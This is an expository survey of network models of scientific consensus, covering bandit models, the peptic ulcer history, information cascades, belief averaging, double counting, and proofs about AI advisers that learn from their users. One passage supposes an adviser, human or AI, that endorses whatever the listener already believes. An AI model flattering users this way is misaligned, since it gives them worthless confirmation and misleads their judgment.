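# Network models of scientific consensus under biased or redundant information

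## How a scientific community is modelled as a network of learners

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication within a group affects what its members come to believe. Researchers build simplified communities, on paper or in a computer, whose members test rival theories, see some of one another's results and revise their beliefs. They then check whether the community settles on the true theory, a false one or neither. Much of this work concerns communities that receive some information that is biased, repeated or uninformative. Such experiments are difficult to run on real communities. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, points out that an experimenter might rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten people but could hardly do so among ten thousand, and cannot ask people to switch off their confirmation bias to see how a group would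 do without it.

### The peptic ulcer case

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Nineteenth-century doctors attributed ulcers mainly to either stomach acid or bacteria, and microscopists had found bacteria in ulcerated stomachs by 1875. Yet for most of the twentieth century doctors treated ulcers by reducing acid, and the ulcers often came back.

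The bacterial explanation returned around 1980. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw small curved bacteria in stomach biopsies from about half the patients he examined, and noticed that the nearby tissue was always inflamed. Barry Marshall, a young clinician, managed to grow the organism, later named *Helicobacter pylori*. In a study of 100 patients, the two men found it in almost everyone with an ulcer. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), which announced their prize, the bacterium causes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers, and a short course of antibiotics and acid-reducing drugs cures them.

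In the usual account, one study led to the lost decades of research on bacteria and peptic ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people. Šešelja and Straßer write in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that, according to many historians, scientists took both the bacterial hypothesis and its rival seriously until that year. Zollman used this account as his example of a field that converged too soon. On his reading, this could happen without anyone cheating, because scientists believed a careful and widely read study, dropped the right hypothesis, and so stopped producing the results that could have revived it.

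The historical record only partly supports this reading. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer published. Four mention bacteria as a possible cause, only one of them in any detail, while 145 contain the string "acid". Interest in bacteria had declined for other reasons. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and their colleagues could not reproduce the findings. Cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion worked fairly well as a treatment. Many physicians had come to blame stress, or several causes at once, so the field never faced a simple choice between two theories. The sample excludes work in other languages, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that one paper ended a thriving research programme.

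Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case cannot show harm from too much communication, and they doubt that historians will easily find one that does. The episode still shows that a community of competent people can abandon a correct hypothesis and leave it almost untested for decades. The standard model represents one way this can happen.

### The two-armed bandit

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the model in 1998, and Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* applied it to science in 2007. The model's core is a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options whose success rates the chooser can learn only by trying them. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler with two arms has to divide the pulls between exploring, to find out which arm pays better, and exploiting the arm that has paid better so far.

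In the scientific version, the arms are theories, or treatments based on them. Theory A is the established one, and everybody knows it succeeds half the time. Theory B is new and succeeds with probability 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, where e is a small positive number. No scientist in the model knows which of the two probabilities is correct. The modeller usually makes B the better theory, so a community that settles on A has made a mistake.

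Each scientist starts with a random credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is the better theory. In every round, scientists whose credence is above 0.5 test B a fixed number of times, and the others work with A. They all share their results with their neighbours in the network, then revise their credences using every trial they have seen.

They revise by Bayes' rule, which here comes down to one number. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If B is better, each success has probability 0.5 + e and each failure 0.5 − e; if B is worse, the two figures change places. So each success multiplies the odds that B is better by (0.5 + e)/(0.5 − e), each failure divides them by the same amount, and a success and a failure cancel. Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal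 Network Epistemology*, give the rule in closed form. For a scientist with credence c who has seen k successes in n trials of B, her own and her neighbours' together, it amounts to:

L = ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

new credence = L × c / (L × c + 1 − c)

The exponent 2k − n is just successes minus failures.

If e = 0.01 and a scientist with credence 0.50 sees six successes in ten trials, she has two more successes than failures. The likelihood ratio is therefore (0.51/0.49) squared, or about 1.083, and her credence rises to 0.52. If a neighbour then reports four successes in ten trials, the combined results have equal numbers of successes and failures, and her credence returns to 0.50. With e = 0.1, her own results alone would have raised her credence to 0.69.

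When e is small, research is therefore slow and its results often mislead. At e = 0.01, a scientist needs about 115 more successes than failures to raise their confidence in the better theory from 0.50 to 0.99. On average, that theory produces 51 successes and 49 failures per hundred trials, so reaching 0.99 takes some 5,750 trials. About 35% of the ten-trial batches will contain more failures than successes and so count against the better theory.

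### Why work on theory A teaches nothing about theory B

A trial of A succeeds with probability one half whether B is better or worse, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it changes no one's credence. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) point out in *Scientific Polarization* that a scientist's belief can therefore change only if she or one of her neighbours tests B. Scientists who favour A read their colleagues' reports but produce no data on whether B is better.

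In Zollman's example, four medical researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one, which it is. The two researchers above 0.5 try it, and each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four learn of both results, and their credences drop to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since nobody is now above 0.5, nobody tries the better treatment again. The chance of both results being discouraging was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most hopeful researcher had not learned of her colleague's result, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the treatment again, which could have corrected the error.

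The trap depends on assumptions that a critic can reasonably question. Zollman himself notes that it would disappear if evidence about both treatments kept arriving regardless of what people worked on, or if work on the old treatment also produced evidence about the new one. The scientists are also what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) calls "myopic", meaning that they never test the theory they think worse just to learn something, though real researchers sometimes do. Still, the person who runs an exploratory trial bears the burden of it while everyone who reads the result benefits, so there is some reason to expect too few of these trials.

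A community has reached consensus when all its members favour the same theory, true or false. Simulations commonly stop at a false consensus once everyone has given up on B, or at a true consensus once everyone's credence in B has passed a high threshold. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, set the threshold at 0.99, and Zollman set it at 0.9999. If B really is better, a scientist at 0.99 who goes on testing it has at most about a one in a hundred chance of ever falling back to 0.5. At 0.9999, the chance is at most about one in ten thousand.

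Lock-in is a consensus that further evidence no longer corrects, or that stops anyone from gathering such evidence. In the model, universal agreement on A is the clearest case, because nobody then tests B and the community can lose a good new idea permanently. Agreement on B is less dangerous because people who favour B keep testing it. If B is the worse theory, they will always drop it eventually, as its failures accumulate.

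Stalling is a lasting failure to reach consensus or to gather the evidence that would settle the question. Two camps that disregard each other's data have stalled, however much data each collects. O'Connor and Weatherall see something close to this in the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics.

Ulcer research around 1950 resembles lock-in on the wrong theory, except that the field eventually abandoned that theory. Warren came upon the bacteria in biopsies by chance, when hardly anyone was pursuing the bacterial hypothesis. The model does not allow for chance findings about a neglected theory, so lock-in that is permanent in the model probably lasts in practice only until somebody makes such a finding.

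### Who sees whose results

The communication network is the pattern of who sees whose results or beliefs. Modellers draw it as dots joined by lines, and a few simple shapes recur in the literature. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. In a ring, which Zollman also calls a cycle, each scientist in the circle sees only the results of the two beside her. In a star, one scientist at the hub exchanges results with all the others, who exchange results only with her. Zollman's wheel combines a ring with a hub.

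With ten scientists, the complete network has 45 links, the ring has 10 and the star has 9. The ring and the star have almost the same number of links but distribute them differently. In the ring, each scientist learns from three sets of trials, her own and those of her two neighbours. In the star, the hub learns from all ten sets, while each of the others learns from two, her own and the hub's.

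In the standard model, scientists share their own data with their neighbours but do not relay data they receive, so results travel only one step. A discouraging batch of results in the ring reaches two other people. It can affect the far side of the circle only indirectly, if those two lose confidence in B and stop testing it, which deprives their own neighbours of data. The same batch from the hub of a star, or from anyone in a complete network, reaches all nine colleagues. An encouraging batch spreads just as widely, so it is not obvious in advance which shape serves a community better. Zollman's answer, discussed under "Simulations of communities that share honest evidence", is that fewer links can make learning slower but more reliable.

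### Sharing evidence and sharing beliefs

In the standard model, scientists share data with each other. In another large family of models, people share only their conclusions, and listeners adjust their beliefs towards what they hear. The best-known version is the statistician Morris DeGroot's belief averaging, in which each person's new belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to.

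A case with two people shows the difference. Each starts with a credence of 0.50, runs ten trials of B at e = 0.01, gets six successes and moves to 0.52. If they exchange data, each now has twelve successes in twenty trials and moves to 0.54. If they exchange credences and average them, they stay at 0.52, although together they have twice the evidence that either had alone. If instead both had read about the same ten trials, 0.52 would be the right answer, and anyone comparing the data would see that the trials were the same. Both people report 0.52 in either situation, so no one can tell from the credences alone how much evidence lies behind them or whose evidence it was.

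A listener with perfect knowledge of the network could sometimes work this out, but she would need to reason about what each person had seen, what each had heard from the others, and how each had interpreted it. Zollman describes modelling such people as possible but extraordinarily difficult. Most modellers give their agents a rule of thumb instead, and many of the errors in those models come from the rule.

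### Biased, redundant and uninformative input

Scientists who share honest data can still be misled by chance, but Bayes' rule gives the data they see its proper weight. It no longer does so when they treat repeated or selected reports as new, unselected evidence. This can happen in several ways, which need different remedies.

A **biased source** is one whose reports someone has selected or produced to favour one conclusion. Suppose a laboratory runs two batches of ten trials of B, gets six successes in the first and four in the second, and publishes only the second. A reader at 0.50 moves down to 0.48 even though every published figure is true, whereas the full record of ten successes in twenty trials would have left her at 0.50. Weatherall and colleagues study two such practices from the tobacco industry's campaign against research on smoking. In biased production, the industry pays for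 its own studies and publishes the favourable ones. In selective sharing, it runs no studies and promotes independent results that suit it. To correct for either practice, a reader has to know or estimate what she has not been shown.

A **redundant source** repeats information the listener already has while appearing to add to it. Suppose a chemist reads that a new catalyst succeeded in six runs out of ten, and the next day a colleague tells her about "a group that got six out of ten". Both reports describe the same runs. If she counts them twice, her credence ends at 0.54 when the evidence supports 0.52. The repetition moves her in the direction the evidence points, but too far, and the harm depends on whether the original result was lucky. To correct the error, she needs to know where the colleague's information came from, not whether it is accurate.

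**Uninformative confirmation** is agreement that would have come whether or not the belief was true. Palmer's study is a nearly pure example. He used haematoxylin and eosin, a stain unsuited to showing spiral bacteria, although two earlier researchers he cited had stressed the need for a silver stain. He could therefore expect to see clean tissue whether or not the bacteria were there. Such a negative result has a likelihood ratio near 1, and a large sample does little to help, since 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1. Doctors who already thought the stomach was sterile could nevertheless take 1,180 negative findings as massive support.

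People, like stains, can supply uninformative confirmation. Zollman gives the example of a group who must guess in turn whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each person draws a few marbles in private and then announces a guess. Once two people have said "red", a third who reasons correctly may say "red" whatever he has drawn, and the fourth person then learns almost nothing about the bag from his guess. Agreement from an adviser, human or AI, who endorses whatever the listener already believes is similarly uninformative (see "Models of an adviser that confirms what the researcher believes"). To judge such agreement, the listener has to consider how likely it would have been if her belief were false.

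These faults can occur together. In Weatherall and colleagues' selective-sharing model, a policy maker may hear of the same discouraging result from both the scientist who obtained it and the propagandist circulating it. Her sample is slanted, and she counts part of it twice.

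## Proofs about copying, averaging and double counting

The examples so far involve only a few people, but economists and statisticians have proved theorems about what copying and repetition do in idealised communities of any size. Each theorem's conclusion holds in every community that meets its assumptions, but may fail in others.

### Copying other people's choices

The marble-guessing game described earlier can produce an information cascade, in which people rationally follow the choices of those before them regardless of their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, 1992) and Banerjee (*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, 1992) worked out the idea independently.

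In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new laboratory technique, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has one private piece of evidence, a signal, that is right with probability p. Each also sees what the earlier people chose, but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose that p is 0.7 and the technique is good. Ana goes first and follows her signal. If she adopts, Ben adopts too when his signal is favourable. When it is unfavourable, it cancels what he has learned from Ana, and he tosses a coin. Chloe then sees both choices. If Ana and Ben have both adopted, Chloe should adopt even if her own signal is unfavourable:

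- Ana's choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33.
- Ben's choice is weaker evidence, since he may have tossed a coin. He adopts after Ana with probability 0.85 if the technique is good and 0.65 if it is bad, a ratio of 1.31.
- Chloe's unfavourable signal has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

The product is 1.31, which gives Chloe a credence of 0.57 that the technique is good. The next person knows that Chloe would have adopted it in any case, so they learn nothing from her choice and are in the same position she was, as is everyone after them.

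We can calculate the chance that a cascade goes wrong from Ana's and Ben's choices. Both adopt with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½, or 59.5%. Both reject with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they differ, their choices cancel out, and Chloe decides as if she were first. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%.

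Someone who relied on her own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps each person a little. But it wastes nearly all of the group's information. If 101 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. An onlooker who sees a thousand people in a row adopt the technique should have a credence of only 0.75 that it is good, the same as after the first two, because the other 998 choices add no information.

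Banerjee gives a starker example, in which a hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, with a slight initial presumption, 51% to 49%, in favour of restaurant A. Ninety-nine have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the presumption and goes to A, and so does everyone else. If she had followed her own signal, the people behind her would have learned of it and gone to B. Her choice is sensible for her but leaves them worse off. Banerjee shows that, before knowing their places in the queue, people might therefore all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

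Having the most expert person decide first can make later decisions worse. Suppose that Ana's signals are right 71% of the time and everybody else's 70%. Ben and everyone after him then always copy her, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. If her signals were slightly less accurate than Ben's, he would follow his own, and later people would learn from two signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone after Ben does better in that case.

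Cascades are also fragile, because little evidence supports them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single public signal can break a long cascade, even if it is slightly less accurate than one person's private signal. When private signals are 75% accurate, 81% of cascades are correct. This share rises to 86% if an average of one public signal arrives for every thousand people, and to 98% with ten per thousand. Lock-in in the bandit model is harder to undo because nobody is producing the missing evidence, whereas people in a cascade have it but don't share it.

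All this depends on people seeing others' choices but not the reasons for them. If signals were visible, contrary ones would accumulate and eventually change people's minds. The choice must also be coarse. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range, where small differences in evidence show up as small differences in action. Finally, private signals must be limited in strength. Zollman notes that a group eventually gets the answer right if someone may receive a signal strong enough to outweigh any amount of contrary social information.

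Scientists who read each other's data are therefore less prone to cascades than scientists who learn only each other's conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee who hears that two other journals have already rejected the paper she is reviewing. In laboratory experiments on cascades, people follow the theory only partly (see "Experiments on how people use repeated and confirming information").

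### Sharing results with neighbours

Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, studied a more general form of the bandit model, in which neighbours see each other's results as well as their choices. They proved that in a connected community, where a chain of observation links every member to every other, all members get the same payoff in the long run. So if one theory works better than the other, everyone ends up using the same theory.

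The proof compares one scientist's success with another's. Suppose Eva watches Finn, who uses theory B for ever. Eva sees endless results from B, so she learns how well it works. She will not settle for a theory she believes is worse, so in the long run she does at least as well as Finn. Because the community is connected, a chain of similar comparisons shows that Finn also does at least as well as Eva.

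The argument works only if everyone wants the same thing and nobody starts out completely certain. Bala and Goyal also assume that people are myopic, like Zollman's scientists, and learn from their neighbours' results without asking why the neighbours chose as they did.

The theorem does not guarantee that the common choice is the better one. When work on A gives no information about B, any finite community may abandon B for good after a run of failures, as Zollman's four medical researchers did. A larger community has more chances for someone to be lucky, but in the 1996 working paper that preceded the article, Bala and Goyal give an example in which even an infinite community can fail.

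Infinitely many people stand in a line. Each sees her own results and those of the person on either side. Everyone also sees the results of the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time and A 50%, and everyone starts with a credence between 0.50 and 0.69 that B is better, so everyone tries B once in the first round. The probability that all five royals fail is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. If they do, each person sees at most eight trials, with those five failures and no more than three successes from herself and her neighbours. Two more failures than successes are enough to bring even a credence of 0.69 below 0.50, so the whole community drops B and never tests it again, even though 60% of the infinitely many trials succeeded.

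Without the Royal Family, the same community is certain to settle on B. Bala and Goyal attribute the difference to local independence. Two people are locally independent if nobody's results reach both of them, so one unlucky batch cannot discourage both. If each of 50 such people has at least a 10% chance of never losing faith in B, the chance that all 50 lose faith is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and it shrinks towards zero as their number grows. One person who persists is enough, because by the earlier theorem everyone else eventually does as well as she does. A Royal Family removes this protection because everyone sees its results, so one unlucky batch can discourage the whole community.

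Bala and Goyal prove that an infinite community with a small Royal Family still learns the truth if its members' initial credences are spread widely enough. For any level of credence in the better theory, B, there must be someone who starts above it. A person who starts high enough keeps testing B through almost any run of bad results. Real fields have a limited number of such people, so in practice a few stubborn researchers would reduce the risk of settling on the worse theory but not eliminate it.

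Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) proved that a royal family can prevent learning even among people who plan ahead and reason strategically about one another, if there is a limit to how strong their private evidence can be.

### Averaging beliefs

DeGroot's belief averaging, the usual model of people who pass on only their opinions, can be written as:

p(t+1) = T p(t)

Here p(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs at time t, and T is a table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each row adds up to 1. People often give some weight to their own current belief.

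If influence can travel from every person to every other, beliefs normally converge on a consensus. The exceptions are networks in which beliefs cycle forever, as when two people keep swapping beliefs. The consensus is an average of the initial beliefs, weighted by each person's influence. A person's influence is the sum of her listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives her, so she is influential if influential people listen to her.

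Ten people in a star network estimate the share of patients that a drug cures. The true share is 0.30. The hub starts with an estimate of 0.90, and the other nine start at 0.30. Everyone gives equal weight to each person she hears, including herself.

| Round | Hub's estimate | Everyone else's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
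| Long run | 0.51 | 0.51 |

After one round the hub's estimate is almost right. She then hears 0.60 from each of her nine colleagues and moves back up, counting her own mistake again as their opinion. They had started at the correct figure and moved only because they listened to her. In a ring with the same starting estimates, the group would settle at 0.36.

When all listening is mutual and people give equal weight to their own opinion and each opinion they hear, a person's influence is her number of connections, including one to herself, divided by the sum of everyone's. In the ten-person ring, everyone's influence is a tenth. In the ten-person star, the hub has 10 of the 28 connections, or 36%, and her influence never falls below a third however many people join.

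In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when a large group of such people learns the truth, assuming that everyone begins with an independent estimate that is right on average but contains some error. They proved that the consensus converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero, because errors cancel only when nobody's error keeps a fixed share of the total. If initial estimates are typically off by 0.10, a ring of 10,000 people has a consensus error of about 0.001. A star of the same size has an error of about 0.033, and adding more people hardly reduces it.

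The number of people who listen to someone can be a poor guide to her influence. In one of Golub and Jackson's networks, each follower listens to herself and to a leader, and the leader's influence depends on how much attention she gives the followers in return. If each follower gives the leader a weight of 1%, and she gives the followers a total of 1%, she has half of all the influence, whatever the size of the group.

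In another of their networks, people stand in a line and give most of their weight to the person in front. If everyone gives 90% to the person in front and 10% to the person behind, and the person at the head gives the 90% to herself, she has about 89% of the influence in a long line, even though only one other person listens to her directly. A result that reaches most researchers through a review of a review could have a similar influence on a field.

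Golub and Jackson also give conditions that rule out such cases. Roughly, no small group may receive vastly more attention than it gives, and no small group may ignore almost everyone else.

How quickly people agree doesn't show whether they are right. If everyone listens only to one person, the group reaches a consensus at once and adopts her error. A large group approaches the truth if each person gives nearly all the weight to herself and divides the rest equally, but this may take a very long time.

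This result depends heavily on the assumption that starting estimates are independent and unbiased. If a faulty instrument has raised everyone's estimate by 0.20, averaging removes the individual errors but not the 0.20, whatever the network. Everyone must also start with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to communities where some people begin with no opinion. Networks that would pool every signal in Golub and Jackson's model may then pool only a fraction of them.

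### Counting the same evidence more than once

If people start with independent estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, averaging them once, weighted by accuracy, is correct under Bayes' rule. Averaging the same way again in the next round is a mistake, because the estimates are no longer independent. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for possible repetition in what people hear. As a result of this bias, a person's influence depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate.

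The chemist who counted one catalyst result twice had weak evidence, and the same mistake causes a larger error when the evidence is stronger. Suppose a study has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a hypothesis, and a reader starts with a credence of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1. The study moves her to odds of 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. She then hears of it twice more, from a colleague and from a review article, and mistakes each report for a new study. Her odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which raises her credence to 0.96 even though the evidence still supports only 0.75.

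Her excess confidence also makes her slower to correct an error. If a new study of equal strength points the other way, a reader who counted the first study once returns to a credence of 0.50. She counted it three times, so she falls only to odds of 9 to 1, a credence of 0.90. She would need three such opposing studies in all to return to 0.50.

Multiplying likelihood ratios for the same evidence makes the whole group more confident than its evidence allows, whereas repeated averaging gives some people's evidence too much weight relative to other people's. Suppose three people have read the same study and each holds a credence of 0.75. However often they average their beliefs, they stay at 0.75, because an average can never exceed the highest belief that goes into it. If each instead treats the others' agreement as two further studies, all three rise to 0.96. Golub and Jackson's theorem covers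 only the averaging rule, so it does not rule out this overconfidence.

DeMarzo and colleagues also showed that under persuasion bias, as they model it, people's opinions on many separate issues end up on a single left–right scale. As people go on averaging, most disagreements fade quickly, and the one that fades most slowly follows the main division in who talks to whom, which is the same for every issue. Page (2020), in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, compared this prediction with a large survey of political opinions taken shortly before a French presidential election and found that the opinions were far from one-dimensional. This is evidence against the model as a description of politics, but weaker evidence against persuasion bias itself, because the prediction also requires people to keep the same listening habits on every issue and to talk for long enough.

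A propagandist can exploit people's failure to notice repetition without making any single source unreliable. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, models the owner of several news outlets whose readers know how informative each outlet is but do not realise that the outlets' content may be related. The owner does best to have the outlets carry bad news together and good news at different times, so that bad news appears on fewer occasions and good news on more. Checking each outlet's record separately would not reveal the manipulation.

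### When further agreement is further evidence

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether a non-expert should be swayed when she hears that many experts hold a view and few reject it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that she often should not. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, she can predict theirs, so hearing it from a hundred followers should not change her confidence in it.

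Goldman put the argument in terms of likelihood ratios. Once the guru has asserted a claim, a slavish follower will endorse it with probability 1 whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and his agreement adds no evidence. A partly independent follower, who would sometimes notice a mistake, does add evidence because he is at least slightly more likely to agree when the claim is true. If he endorses 90% of the guru's true claims and 60% of the false ones, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the guru's assertion alone raises a listener's probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.75, this follower's agreement raises it to 0.82. Agreement from a fully independent expert as reliable as the guru would have raised it to 0.90.

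In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady rejects Goldman's principle. He accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add something and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), also argues that numbers can matter when people rely on one another. A person who defers to an expert may still have judged that expert's competence and watched for signs of error, and a listener can learn something from that.

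The objection is strongest when the listener is unsure how reliable the guru is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he is right 75% of the time and that he is guessing. His assertion then raises her credence in his claim from 0.50 to about 0.63. If she learns that many sensible people have chosen to follow him, and this raises her confidence that he is competent from 50% to 90%, her credence in the claim rises to about 0.73, even though none of the followers has examined it. Goldman's calculation omits this effect if it treats the guru's reliability as known. However many followers he has, their trust in him cannot raise her credence above 0.75, the value it would have if she were sure he was competent.

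So the two sides disagree more about how often real followers resemble Goldman's than about the arithmetic. Such followers need not be gullible. In the cascade described earlier, Ben's decision to adopt after Ana provides some evidence for the technique, because he might have rejected it. Chloe's decision provides none, although she is just as intelligent and has an equally good signal.

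## Proofs about an AI adviser that learns from the people it advises

In the star network described earlier, the person at the hub heard her own mistake repeated by nine colleagues and took it for their opinion. A shared AI adviser that learns from its users is also at the hub of a network. It combines their beliefs and sends the result to everyone, so a user may hear her own view repeated as if it came from someone else.

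Two recent papers prove what can happen when an AI adviser learns from the people it advises. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models people who keep gathering evidence and grow more confident as they do. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin et al., 2026) models people who each start with one piece of evidence and then update only by averaging beliefs.

### A loop that multiplies confidence

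Suppose 100 chemists and one AI are estimating the melting point of a new compound. In every round, each measures it once, with an independent random error. Each chemist's private belief is the average of her own measurements. Her aggregate belief combines her private belief with the AI's latest report. The AI receives only the aggregate beliefs, pools them with its own measurements, and broadcasts the result as its report.

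Everyone weights beliefs by confidence, which we can count as the number of measurements that would justify it. The rules are:

person's new confidence = her measurements so far + λ₂ × AI's last confidence

AI's new confidence = its measurements so far + λ₁ × sum of people's last confidences

Here λ₂ is a person's trust in the AI, and λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person, meaning the weight it gives that person's report. A trust of 1 leaves the stated confidence unchanged, while a trust of 0.2 reduces ten measurements' worth of confidence to two. Adding up confidences counts some evidence more than once, because the AI's report already includes what the chemist told it earlier.

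To find out when this matters, we can follow one extra unit of confidence around the loop. If one chemist becomes more confident by one measurement's worth, the AI's confidence rises by λ₁ in the next round. In the round after that, the confidence of each of the N − 1 people rises by λ₁ × λ₂, where N counts the people and the AI together. The original unit has become (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ units, so the threshold is:

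(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

When the product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and they die out. When it is above 1, the echoes grow without limit, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the community then fails to converge on the truth with probability 1. When it is exactly 1, beliefs still converge on the truth, but with more confidence than the evidence justifies. With 100 people and one AI, N is 101 and the threshold is 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1. If trust is equal in both directions, any trust value above 0.1 is enough for a false lock-in.

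The theorem as printed refers to the private belief, which cannot be right, because the average of a person's own independent measurements always converges on the truth, whatever the AI does. The result does hold for the aggregate belief, which the proof uses. The paper also states that every member of a network fails to learn the truth if the largest eigenvalue of its table of trust weights exceeds 1 and the table is invertible. This is too strong, since two people who trust each other very little will learn the truth even if the table also includes a separate, overconfident pair. Neither error affects the threshold for a shared AI adviser.

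### How wrong the locked-in belief is

The theorem shows that the error never disappears, but not how large it is. We can calculate its size for the chemists from the same rules. We assume a single measurement is typically off by 1 degree, and compare a community whose mutual trust is 0.05 with one whose mutual trust is 0.2.

| | Trust 0.05 | Trust 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of an echo each time round the loop | × 0.25 | × 4 |
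| Each person's confidence after 20 rounds, in measurements | 27 | about 1,050,000 |
| Typical error after 20 rounds | 0.17 degrees | 0.09 degrees |
| Typical error after 200 rounds | 0.05 degrees | 0.09 degrees |

After 20 rounds, the whole community has made only 2,020 measurements, but the more trusting chemists are each as confident as if they had seen about a million. Early results have the most influence because they have been round the loop most often. Each pair of rounds counts a quarter as much as the pair before, so the first two rounds supply three quarters of the people's measurements' total contribution to the final belief. Later measurements are just as good but have too little weight to average out errors in the early ones.

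Yet the locked-in chemists are closer to the truth after 20 rounds, because they have pooled many people's early results. The less trusting chemists make little use of one another's work and become more accurate only after about 70 to 100 rounds. So with many users and independent errors, lock-in may leave a community nearly right but unable to improve. Lock-in would be far more harmful if the early results shared a bias or if the truth later changed, because chemists who are as confident as if they had a million measurements would barely respond to new ones.

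### How easily the threshold is crossed

A threshold of 0.1 looks easy to cross, and it falls as the number of users grows. With 10,000 users, mutual trust above 0.01 would be enough. But this assumes that the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the number of people grows. If developers built the AI to give the whole crowd only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if people gave the AI's report more weight than its stated confidence warranted. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, giving the example that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private conversation with five friends.

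The argument also doesn't depend on the adviser being an AI. If 101 people all heard one another's aggregate beliefs directly, one unit of confidence would become 100 × λ units in a single round, so confidence would grow whenever trust (λ) was above 0.01. An AI changes how many people a single adviser can listen to and answer.

The paper extends the result to trust that differs between people and changes over time. Lock-in still follows if trust changes slowly enough and the sum, over all users, of the product of the two trust values stays above some fixed number greater than 1. Lock-in is not guaranteed if people rely on the AI less as they notice its mistakes. The sections "Simulations of research communities that share AI tools" and "Measurements of real AI advisers and real scientific fields" cover the paper's simulation with language models and its analysis of chat logs.

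### An AI that averages its users' beliefs

Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI, which they call an aggregator, to belief averaging. People each begin with one unbiased estimate and get no further evidence. These estimates are equally accurate, so the best possible consensus is their simple average. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the consensus people reach.

In each round, the AI takes an average of people's current beliefs, m(t). The weights in this average, called training weights, represent how much each person or group contributes to the AI's training data. The AI's output, a(t), then moves part of the way towards the new average:

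a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

The higher ρ is, the closer the AI stays to its earlier output and the more slowly it updates. People still average the beliefs of those they listen to, but each person gives the AI a share β of the weight, called the person's reliance on the AI.

Suppose three people all listen to the first person with weight 0.5 and to each of the other two with weight 0.25. The AI gives everyone equal training weight, and each person's reliance on it is 0.2. The first person starts with an estimate of 0.90 and the other two with 0.30, so the ideal consensus is 0.50.

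| | First person's influence | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Fast AI (ρ = 0.2) | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Slow AI (ρ = 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Ideal | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

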